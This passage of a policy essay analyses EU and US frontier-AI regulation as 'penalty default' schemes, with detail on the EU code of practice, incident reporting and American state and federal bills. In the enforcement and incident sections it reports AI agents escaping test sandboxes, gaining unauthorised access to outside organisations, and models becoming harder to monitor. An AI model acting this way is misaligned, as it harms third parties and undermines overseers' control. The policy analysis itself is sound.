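The political scientist Burkhard Eberlein, who studied the Florence Forum, expected hierarchy to become more important once the Forum had solved the technical puzzles, because companies could then see who would win and lose, and discussion could no longer settle the matter. Rangoni and Zeitlin traced electricity regulation through later rounds of policymaking and found more support for the view that experimentalism keeps renewing itself, because new problems keep arising. But Eberlein's worry still applies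 to each particular problem, since a company may share information freely while everyone is puzzled and stop when it realises it will lose out from the answer.

#### The sceptical reading

A sceptic would say that ordinary government power explains the results in all these cases. Congress ordered incumbents to rent out their networks, Ofcom could have BT investigated, and the EU fixed roaming prices by law. Even in Florence, the Commission made clear that it could still use its legal powers. Adrienne Héritier, whose work on plastic and paper makers also stressed the role of threats, interprets the Forum as cooperation in the shadow of hierarchy.

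The telecom cases mostly favour the sceptic. In each case the authority could impose its fallback and accept the results. State commissions could set a price for a line, and the EU could cap the price of a call. Officials would hesitate to impose the unworkable fallback that Sabel and Zeitlin describe, which makes it a weaker threat. Florence may have been an exception because the Commission could use competition law against one obstructive company without badly damaging the whole market.

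Their argument is stronger on what happens after the threat. The EU's roaming caps lowered prices, but regulators learned little from them, whereas the American rules led the parties to present competing evidence. Both relied on official power, but the American rules also gave companies a reason to show their figures, because those figures could change the terms.

### Nobody wants to rent a safety test

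Telecom regulators had help from market entrants, which an AI regulator would lack. An entrant wanted something specific from the incumbent, lost money every month it went without it, and employed engineers who understood phone networks. It read the incumbent's cost study closely because it would have to pay the resulting price. The people a dangerous AI model might harm do not know they are the ones at risk, cannot read a test transcript, and have no contract to negotiate.

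Rival AI developers know how to test a model, but they have the wrong incentives because they do not need access to a competitor's model to sell their own. They might expose a competitor's weak safeguards, or they might prefer easy exit conditions for everybody. A developer's customers also have the wrong incentives. A telecom entrant wanted the incumbent to give way, but a bank waiting for a restricted model wants the restriction lifted, so it would side with the developer.

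An agency could try to create an opponent by paying independent experts to examine the developer's evidence and submit their own. The "best information available" rule would suit this scheme because, if the developer withheld its results, the agency would decide on the experts' results alone. The experts would need good access. Following the standard that BT's promises suggest, they could get the same version of the model, the same tools and as much computing time as the developer's own testers. When ENISA tested Mythos 5, by contrast, outsiders could not find out which configuration it had.

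Final-offer arbitration could settle some disputes about the exit. Suppose a developer proposes 200 hours of outside attacks on its safeguards, the experts propose 600, and the agency must pick one of the two. A developer that proposed 20 hours would probably lose, and so would experts who proposed 10,000. As under the FCC's rules, both proposals would have to meet a legal minimum. The method works for quantities on which either side could reasonably be a little wrong, but it would be a bad way to decide whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the agency might have to choose between two answers it did not believe.

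The consequences of a regulator's mistakes also differ. If a state set the price of a phone line $2 too low, the incumbent lost some money until the next review. An agency that accepts weak evidence about a dangerous model may be unable to correct its decision, particularly if the developer has let people download the weights. A nine-month timetable suited copper wires, which stay in the ground for decades, but it would often outlast the AI model in dispute. That is another reason to keep an untested model restricted during the review, whereas American incumbents kept their networks to themselves while they negotiated.

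## The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as a fallback scheme

The EU's AI Act lets the makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, either follow a code of practice or prove to the European Commission in some other way that they obey the law. This looks similar to the choice faced by American phone companies, which knew that a state commission would set their terms if they refused to negotiate. The EU's arrangement works as a fallback rule only if companies that refuse the code end up worse off than those that sign it. Four months after enforcement began, there is little public evidence that they do.

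### What happens to a developer that does nothing

The Act's heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a danger that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the European market. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 400 trillion useful calculations a second would reach that total in about 29 days.

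A developer can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model's particular characteristics make it less risky than the rule assumes, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. This part of the Act is a fallback rule because the heavier duties apply if the developer stays silent, but it can have them lifted by providing good evidence.

But the evidence will mostly be about weak models, since the developer of a dangerous one has no evidence to rebut the presumption with. A developer may also build a strong model without crossing the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) warns that the threshold is undermined by more efficient training and by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The European Commission's *Recital 111* closes part of this gap by counting the computing power a developer uses to generate training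 data. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, but it must first suspect what the model can do.

The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it with up-to-date methods, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties appear in *Article 55*, in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the Act. Developers cannot opt out of them, but they can choose how to show that they have complied. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, which covers all general-purpose developers, a company may rely on a code of practice until a European standard exists. A company that follows neither must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55 contains the same provisions for systemic risk.

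A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but the code is not a safe harbour, because the Commission can still disagree. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that signatories benefit from a "presumption of conformity", but the Act uses that phrase only for companies that follow a European standard.

The Act also contained a threat meant to get the code written. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. This threat was much weaker than the American land ban, because the Act says only that the Commission "may" write such rules, and a committee of national governments could have blocked them. A company that disliked disclosure might have been content if nobody had acted, because the duties in Articles 53 and 55 would have started with no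 agreed detail and the Commission could not have enforced them for another year.

The Commission has much stronger powers over a company that ignores a direct question. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself and ask for corrective measures. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, it can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The Commission can impose these fines for ignoring a request, giving incomplete or misleading answers, or refusing access to a model.

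Developers take a risk if they don't answer the Commission's questions, but the Commission has to know what to ask. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025).

### What a signatory has to reveal

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to models with systemic risk, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full. A company that signs this chapter agrees to send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, several documents it would otherwise keep private.

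| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days after the developer approves it | Measurable levels of risk, the safeguards planned for each level, and an estimate of when the developer's models will reach a new level |
| Model report | By the day the model goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report | Why the developer considers the risks acceptable, what would undermine that judgment, test results, safeguards and their limits, and plans for the next six months |
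| First incident report | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | What happened, who suffered, what led to it and how the developer is responding |
| Final incident report | Within 60 days after the developer resolves the incident | The root cause, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed |

The developer may not redact the framework, and may redact the model report only if national security law requires it. The developer must update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless little has changed or a better model is about to replace them.

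The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

Several of these rules are aimed at companies that show only their best results. The model report must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Independent experts must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an existing one or the developer looked for qualified experts and could not appoint any.

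The developer still makes many of the choices that determine what the results mean. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused to do something dangerous in testing, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success at the task, on the assumption that the model could have done it. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 30 and refuses 40. A developer using OpenAI's method would report a score of 70 percent, and one that counts refusals as failures would report 30 percent, though both would have handed over all their results. OpenAI made the cautious choice and partly disclosed it. Martino Lena objects that the code neither identifies such choices nor compels developers to disclose them as choices, so a developer can meet its requirements "while disclosing little". She proposes that the AI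 Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make these decisions, so that it could compare their answers.

The public learns much less than the AI Office. A signatory only has to publish summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Published documents therefore don't reliably show whether a company is keeping its promises.

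Another, more basic difference between the code and a penalty default is that developers don't have to wait for the AI Office before selling a model. A signatory decides for itself whether the risks are acceptable, submits its report and starts selling. A developer that has not signed can start selling just as soon. If the AI Office finds a signatory's report unconvincing, it has to begin a case against a product that people are already using.

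### Who wrote the code, and did they soften it?

The container committee described earlier let the companies that would benefit most write the design. The Commission avoided this by appointing independent experts to draft the code, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service. Developers, campaign groups and other experts commented on several drafts over nine months. Developers could therefore point out what would not work, but had no formal veto.

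The drafters missed the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the Commission published the final version of the code on 10 July. The duties still began on time three weeks later, unlike the Act's high-risk rules, which lawmakers have since postponed.

It is hard to tell how much pressure from companies changed the text. Counting commitments reveals little, because one commitment can contain a dozen obligations; the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, had 16 on systemic risk, and the final version has ten. A more significant loss is the absence of performance indicators, numbers that would show whether a developer was meeting its aims. The Act encourages them "as appropriate". The third draft left them out, told readers not to expect them in the final version, and said that the reporting commitments had been sharpened instead. Without them, outsiders will find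 it harder to notice a developer falling behind than they did with the car makers.

Other parts of the final text are also weak. For example, a promise not to retaliate against employees who report dangers appears only in a list of possible signs of a "healthy risk culture". But the drafters kept unredacted reports, random samples and outside testing, which would give a regulator the most information. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said the final code still placed a disproportionate burden on developers.

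### Signers and refusers

More than 20 companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign because it thought the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

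The Commission offered signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission warned that companies that declined to sign might receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about how they were complying. It suggested that these companies could compare their own measures with those in the code and explain the differences.

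This warning is the closest thing in the scheme to a penalty for refusing to sign. Suppose that following the code would cost a developer €12 million a year and documenting its own approach would cost €5 million. Refusing would save it €7 million. If the extra requests and evaluations would cost it €10 million, it should sign only if it thinks the chance of receiving them is higher than 70 percent.

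In the code's first year that chance was close to zero, since the Commission could not yet enforce the duties. Most of the leading Western developers signed anyway, so the warning was probably not their main reason. Several already published safety frameworks and tested their models for dangerous capabilities. Signing might cost only €4 million for a developer that already does most of what the code requires, and that developer would sign without any threat. Signing would then mostly identify the developers for which it costs little, just as speaking up under full damages identified the ordinary millers. The developers the AI Office knows least about would be the most likely to refuse.

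### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have signed the code or be complying in another way. It also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

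*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was security, including whether developers ran their models in environments that the models could not escape.

By then the AI Office could ask about the Hugging Face break-in and about a second case, in which one of Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the office documents. The office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

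According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

The code says a model report should mention, for example, that a model's written reasoning has become harder for humans to read. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI's public system card for GPT-6 Astra described such a problem, and that OpenAI released the model anyway. The Commission may have asked its last question to check an account it already had. But it may also have learned more from the public system card and the news than from the confidential report, which would be a poor result for a scheme meant to give regulators information the public doesn't have.

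On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month, though the decision might slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The requests show what a formal power adds to a voluntary arrangement. In the spring, Commission officials could only ask for access to Mythos. In the autumn, they could back their requests with the threat of a fine, and both companies replied. The public doesn't know how much information the replies contained.

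### Have the refusers fared worse?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which may soon face investigations, both signed the code. Reports of the planned investigations name only those two companies, although Meta, which refused to sign, had also announced a serious containment failure by late August.

This does not prove that signing gets a company into trouble. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems, and Meta's failure may have been less serious. Requests for information are also confidential, so Meta may have received many of them. Virkkunen's remark that the first requests went to developers around the world suggests that some recipients had not signed. Still, a developer now deciding whether to sign can't point to any company that has faced public consequences for refusing.

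A developer can see that two companies volunteered information and then got more questions. Such consequences add to a developer's cost of exit, *E*, and the code only partly limits them. Under the code, an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the Commission can still act on what the report contains. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. The Act does not specify how much these commitments should reduce the fine, so a company cannot work out in advance how much it would save by signing.

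The Commission could hardly have ignored agents that hacked outsiders just because the developers had been open about it. Staying silent would not have been safe either, since the victims might well have made the break-ins public themselves. How other developers respond will depend on what the Commission punishes. Careful developers have little to fear from reporting if it fines a company for weak containment, but the next company will disclose less if the Commission relies mainly on the company's own candid account of what went wrong.

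The Commission could also make its warning more believable with almost no effort. Each year it could publish the average number of requests and evaluations for signatories and the average for refusers, without naming any of them. If the refusers' average was no higher, everyone would know that the warning was empty, so publishing the figures would presumably give the Commission a good reason to scrutinize refusers more than signatories.

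### Does the code demand more than the Act?

Meta's objection has some basis in the text. The code generally requires independent experts, whom Article 55 does not mention. The code also asks developers to forecast when their models will reach a new level of risk, which Article 55 does not.

The reply is that a code is supposed to be more detailed than the law it explains. Article 56 calls for the code to cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks. A developer that tests its own model may miss what an outsider would find, so outside testing is a reasonable way to meet a duty to use up-to-date methods. A company that thinks the code goes too far can prove in another way that it complies with the law.

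But this reply exposes a weakness in the design. A penalty default is supposed to be more demanding than the exit from it. If a developer that refuses to sign the code can satisfy the Commission with less information than a signatory gives, then signing, which is the exit, is more demanding than the default. The more persuasive Meta's objection is, the more reason other developers have to refuse too.

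The Commission could fix this without making anyone sign the code. It could require non-signatories to supply the same basic facts as signatories, including all relevant test results and random samples, while leaving them free to choose other safeguards. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their measures with the code, which would achieve some of this. It would work better if they had to submit the comparison by a fixed date, whether or not the Commission asked for it.

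### Incidents that fall between the definitions

The code's reporting deadlines depend on harm that has already happened, so OpenAI's wiki incident did not clearly trigger one. The code defines a "near miss" as a case in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and expects developers to consider near misses when they update their frameworks and model reports. But a near miss alone has no reporting deadline. If an agent escapes and does no damage, the AI Office might not hear of it for months.

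A short list of events that always require a report, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, would add little paperwork and would apply even when nobody was hurt. Requiring a report on every odd test result could produce more reports than a regulator would read, because frontier developers run enormous numbers of tests. The Commission can also ask about near misses directly, but when it asked in the autumn how many incidents there had been, the incidents had already made headlines.

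The Act's exemption for research before a model goes on the market is a bigger gap. Both break-ins happened during tests, so some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover them.

There are decent arguments on the other side. Article 55 covers systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Recital 115 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies the reporting duty to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption should also matter less if the agents ran on models already on sale.

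However, "development" might refer only to further work on a model that a company has already released. And although recitals help to interpret a law, they cannot create duties that its articles lack. No court has decided the question.

The Commission is in a stronger position when a developer uses a model for internal work. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal uses does not cover models with systemic risk. This rule might have applied to Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview in the weeks before the announcement. A sandbox experiment is much harder to describe as putting a system into service.

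This doubt helps the developer, because the Commission has to establish that the law applies before it can punish anyone for a poor answer. Making the law apply from the day training ends would have avoided most of the argument.

### Can the AI Office read what it receives?

The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter themselves worried that the AI Office had too few staff. In a statement with the final text, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, they called for 100 people in the Office's safety unit and 200 in the whole team that implements the Act. They praised the existing staff but wrote that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute, which enforces no regulations, had recruited top researchers by paying more and hiring faster. In November 2026 three organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament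 and researchers including Stuart Russell, made a related complaint in an open letter that Uuk describes. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, so the EU needs to be able to verify those declarations.

In the office's defence, it sent its first requests within three weeks and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The code also shifts much of the work to developers, who run the tests and pay independent experts to run more. The office mainly has to read the results critically, and it can concentrate on the few companies with the most dangerous models.

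Whether it can manage that depends on how many developers there are. Suppose four specialists need six weeks to examine a model report properly, and each developer sends three reports a year, including updates. Reports from ten developers would then keep about 16 specialists busy all year. Reports from a hundred would need about 160, more than the whole safety unit that the drafters asked for.

The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to five to 15 companies. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10²⁵ calculations within a few years, because computing power keeps getting cheaper. The Commission can raise the threshold or make the presumption quicker to rebut. If it does neither, its specialists will spend much of their time on reports about ordinary models, and the developer of a dangerous one will have less reason to expect anyone to read its report closely.

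## American AI laws and bills, and what each does to a silent developer

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI. They are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "a de facto national compliance standard". Most of their requirements apply only to a company that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and has trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. A laboratory that trains a powerful model for its own research and sells nothing can therefore stay silent about most things without breaking these laws.

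### California: promises that the developer writes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights and works with outside experts, but the developer decides what to promise on each topic. According to METR, a developer that breaks one of these promises can owe up to $1 million per violation, the same maximum as for publishing no framework.

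Suppose one developer promises to run 40 named tests on every new model, and another promises to run "appropriate" tests. Each then runs 37. The first developer could owe $3 million if a court counts each missing test separately. The second has probably kept its promise, and might have kept it by running only ten tests. The legally safest framework is therefore one with few measurable commitments. A developer that regrets a strict promise can drop it, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

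Some pressures favor disclosure. Several developers published detailed frameworks before the law existed and would be embarrassed to shorten them in public. Employees who assess risks can report false statements to the state and are protected from retaliation. But embarrassment works best on companies that want a reputation for safety, and regulators most need information from other companies.

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stricter. An analysis for the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the top penalty from $10 million to $1 million and excused false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The second change is fair to a developer that makes an honest mistake, but it may also protect one that ran few tests and knows of no danger. A court might not find such ignorance reasonable, however.

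The amendments also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. If an agent escapes and injures nobody, its developer usually doesn't have to report it, unless the model deceived the developer to get around its controls. Developers also no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally. Instead, they send confidential summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries could be the most useful documents the law produces, if developers do the assessments thoroughly.

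A developer that ignored the law completely for a year might fail to publish a framework and reports on three new models, and fail to send four quarterly summaries. If each missing document counted as one violation, it could owe $8 million. That is 1.6 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.02 percent for one that takes in $40 billion. Few large companies are likely to try this, because they have other reasons not to break the law openly. A more likely problem is that a company files every required document but discloses very little in them.

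### New York: more detail, sooner

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires more detailed frameworks than California's law, leaving developers less room for vague promises. It also gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A report written that quickly may not explain what went wrong, but it lets officials ask while the logs are still recent. A developer that says nothing faces fines similar to California's but can keep selling its model.

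### Illinois: a harsh ban with a small fine

Illinois's SB 315 looks much more like a fallback rule, because a ban applies by default to a large developer that doesn't file. From January 2027, such a developer generally may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

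But the penalty for operating without a statement is at most $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. A developer would hardly notice this, since it is about 0.07 percent of revenue for even the smallest company the rule covers.

Filing could cost a developer more than the fine for staying silent, because Illinois will charge developers a share of the cost of running the scheme. If the scheme cost $5 million a year and eight developers split that equally, each would owe $625,000. A developer that cared only about money would then save $260,000 by staying silent and paying the fine.

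The state may have stronger tools. According to a fact sheet by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, only the attorney general can seek the law's general penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even if the attorney general could add $1 million for a missing statement, the total would be under 0.3 percent of the smallest company's revenue. A court order to stop operating the model would put more pressure on the company, and a legislature that wants the ban to work should state explicitly that the attorney general can ask for one.

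The federal *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models, partly to give Congress data for later laws. A developer that refused to take part, or deployed a model without taking part, would owe at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Over a year, that minimum would be a thousand times the Illinois penalty.

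Illinois will also be the first of the three states to require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. The developer must hand over the materials the auditor reasonably needs, and the auditor must report any serious departure from the framework. The audit makes it harder for a developer to publish a good framework and then ignore it.

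Auditing also makes specific promises riskier. Suppose a developer with a detailed framework expects to break two promises a year, with a $1 million penalty for each. If officials have a 10 percent chance of finding out about each, the expected penalty is $200,000 a year. If an auditor raises that chance to 80 percent, it is $1.6 million. A developer with a vague framework pays nothing in either case. Audits of procedure therefore need a minimum standard for what developers promise in their frameworks, or they will encourage developers to promise less.

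The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced that February, would use liability as the default. A developer would be exempt from liability for critical harms it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, but only if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The exemption is valuable enough that most developers would publish something. But like SB 53, the bill would have trouble with thin protocols, and a developer that had published one would have less to fear from a disaster.

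### Should disclosure come first?

In 2024, before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and prohibited developers from using models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, quoted in an analysis for the California State Assembly, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

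Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. It argued that disclosure rules offered a way out of Newsom's difficulty, because making companies share what they know would let lawmakers choose later measures with better evidence. It cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking, as a warning. It also recommended that outsiders verify what companies publish, under the motto "trust but verify". The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) cite the report and say the law aims for more transparency, but also acknowledge that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care.

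There are good arguments against going further and requiring a regulator to approve models. The regulator would need to know which tests matter, and it may choose badly or take so long that useful products arrive late. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law on similar grounds, saying that the blueprint's most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods "that do not yet exist". A government can also use the power to block models to serve its political interests, and a long approval process favours companies that can afford to wait.

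The opposing case rests on events in 2026. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen told Senate leaders in a letter that companies' voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. SB 53 was already in force, but it did not require OpenAI to report the German wiki incident.

That failure does not by itself justify licensing, because California could have covered the incident by keeping its broader definition of what developers must report. But a broader definition would not produce results from tests that nobody has run. For those missing tests, a fallback rule fits the expert report's reasoning better than SB 53 does.

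### Three federal proposals

As of early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ considerably in how they would treat a developer that offers no evidence.

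| Proposal | Status in early December 2026 | What happens to a silent developer |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on 3 December | It cannot release the model |
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan has revised the July version | It can release the model unless the government blocks it |
| SAFE AI Act | Three representatives released a discussion draft on 2 December | Government evaluators test the model anyway, and the Commerce Secretary can block it |

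#### The MONITOR Act

Schiff's bill, which he announced in a news release carried by Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organisations would carry out the evaluations. Of the American laws and bills, this is the closest to a true penalty default, because a developer could legally stay silent but could not then release its model.

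If a new model would bring in an extra $10 million a day, a developer that withheld its evidence for 60 days would lose $600 million. In Illinois, a developer would pay $60,000 for going 60 days without a disclosure statement. MONITOR's default would also be fairly easy to enforce, since a company cannot secretly release a product to millions of customers.

A rule about release puts little pressure on a developer that is content to use a model internally for its own research for six months. Some of Mythos Preview's worst behaviour appeared during internal use. The value of the information also depends on the verifiers, and if developers may choose among them, a lenient verifier could attract the most business.

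Hashim and colleagues point out that the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in the summer of 2026 at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. Officials can already put pressure on a developer by informally delaying a launch, but a statute could also require the officials to publish their conditions for approval.

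#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, even in its revised form. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrowed much from California. Large developers would have to publish frameworks, follow them and hire auditors. "Very large" developers would also need an assessment by a government-licensed private verifier.

Its best idea is to require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out not to control catastrophic risks adequately. The verifier could keep the licence only by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer had failed to carry out the repair. A verifier that suspects a problem would therefore be safer reporting it. The rule gives the verifier, who has seen the evidence, a reason to be candid, but it gives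 the developer no new one.

The July text also made loss of control and theft of model weights reportable incidents, even if nobody was harmed. Under that text, it would have been much harder for OpenAI to leave its escaped agents out of an incident report.

However, the thresholds would exempt some silent developers. A developer would count as very large only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and at least $10 billion in spending on AI. A company that spent $12 billion but had $2 billion in revenue would not need a verifier. If its revenue were under $50 million, it would not count as large either, so it would not have to publish a framework, even if it were training the most capable model. The new regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

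Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that the July version left developers to decide whether to release dangerous models. The revised bill lets the government block them, but officials can use that power well only if they know about the danger. MONITOR requires a developer to disclose safety information before it can sell a model, whereas FRONTIER lets the government object only after it notices a problem.

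#### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, is the only one of the three with backing from both parties. Beyer's office announced the draft text in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards.

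This is closer to inspection than to a penalty default, because the government would not rely on the developer to volunteer its results. It deals with internal use, where MONITOR is weak. But an inspector running the usual tests can miss a danger that an engineer at the company suspects, and the company would gain nothing by mentioning it. The draft partly addresses this by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. A developer that kept quiet about a suspicion could have to pay for the damage, at least up to the value of its assets.

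The draft would also let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research. Either requirement could be a default, with developers allowed to move faster if they showed they could manage it, but the draft does not appear to use them that way.

Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders, which Jacobs described as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A silent developer would have little to fear from that power, because the Secretary would first have to learn of the danger from somebody else. A simple temporary restriction on untested models would help cover the 18-month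 gap.

### What if Congress overrides the states?

Congress can override a state default. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws, but similar proposals soon followed. A draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte released in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from July, would have permanently overridden state laws on catastrophic risk. In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that combined another override of state laws with a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

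Supporters of a federal override of state laws argue that companies sell the same model in every state and cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. Obernolte and Trahan called for a single national framework that would protect people and support innovation in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). A federal default would also be harder to avoid than a state one. But the three existing state laws are nearly the same, so the confusion is still mostly hypothetical. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far for frontier AI, but thought its override would make it do more harm than good.

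The possibility of an override or a repeal gives developers a reason to wait. Suppose that preparing now for the Illinois audits would cost a developer $4 million, and that preparing in a hurry at the end of 2027 would cost $6 million. If the developer thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that Congress will cancel the audits first, waiting has the lower expected cost.

Americans for Responsible Innovation warned that the July bill would have cancelled state laws immediately, while its market of private verifiers would have taken years to set up. In the meantime, a silent developer might have had no one overseeing it. If Congress wants to replace the state rules, it could cancel each one on the day its federal replacement takes effect. Developers who want the override would then also want the federal regulator to be ready.

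The three December proposals leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift". Developers cannot be sure that the shift will last. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

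### When does a safety report become compelled speech?

Courts can also strike down a disclosure rule. Since *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court has given governments some freedom to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Judges are much stricter about rules that make a company give an opinion. They blocked California, for example, from requiring cancer warnings for glyphosate.

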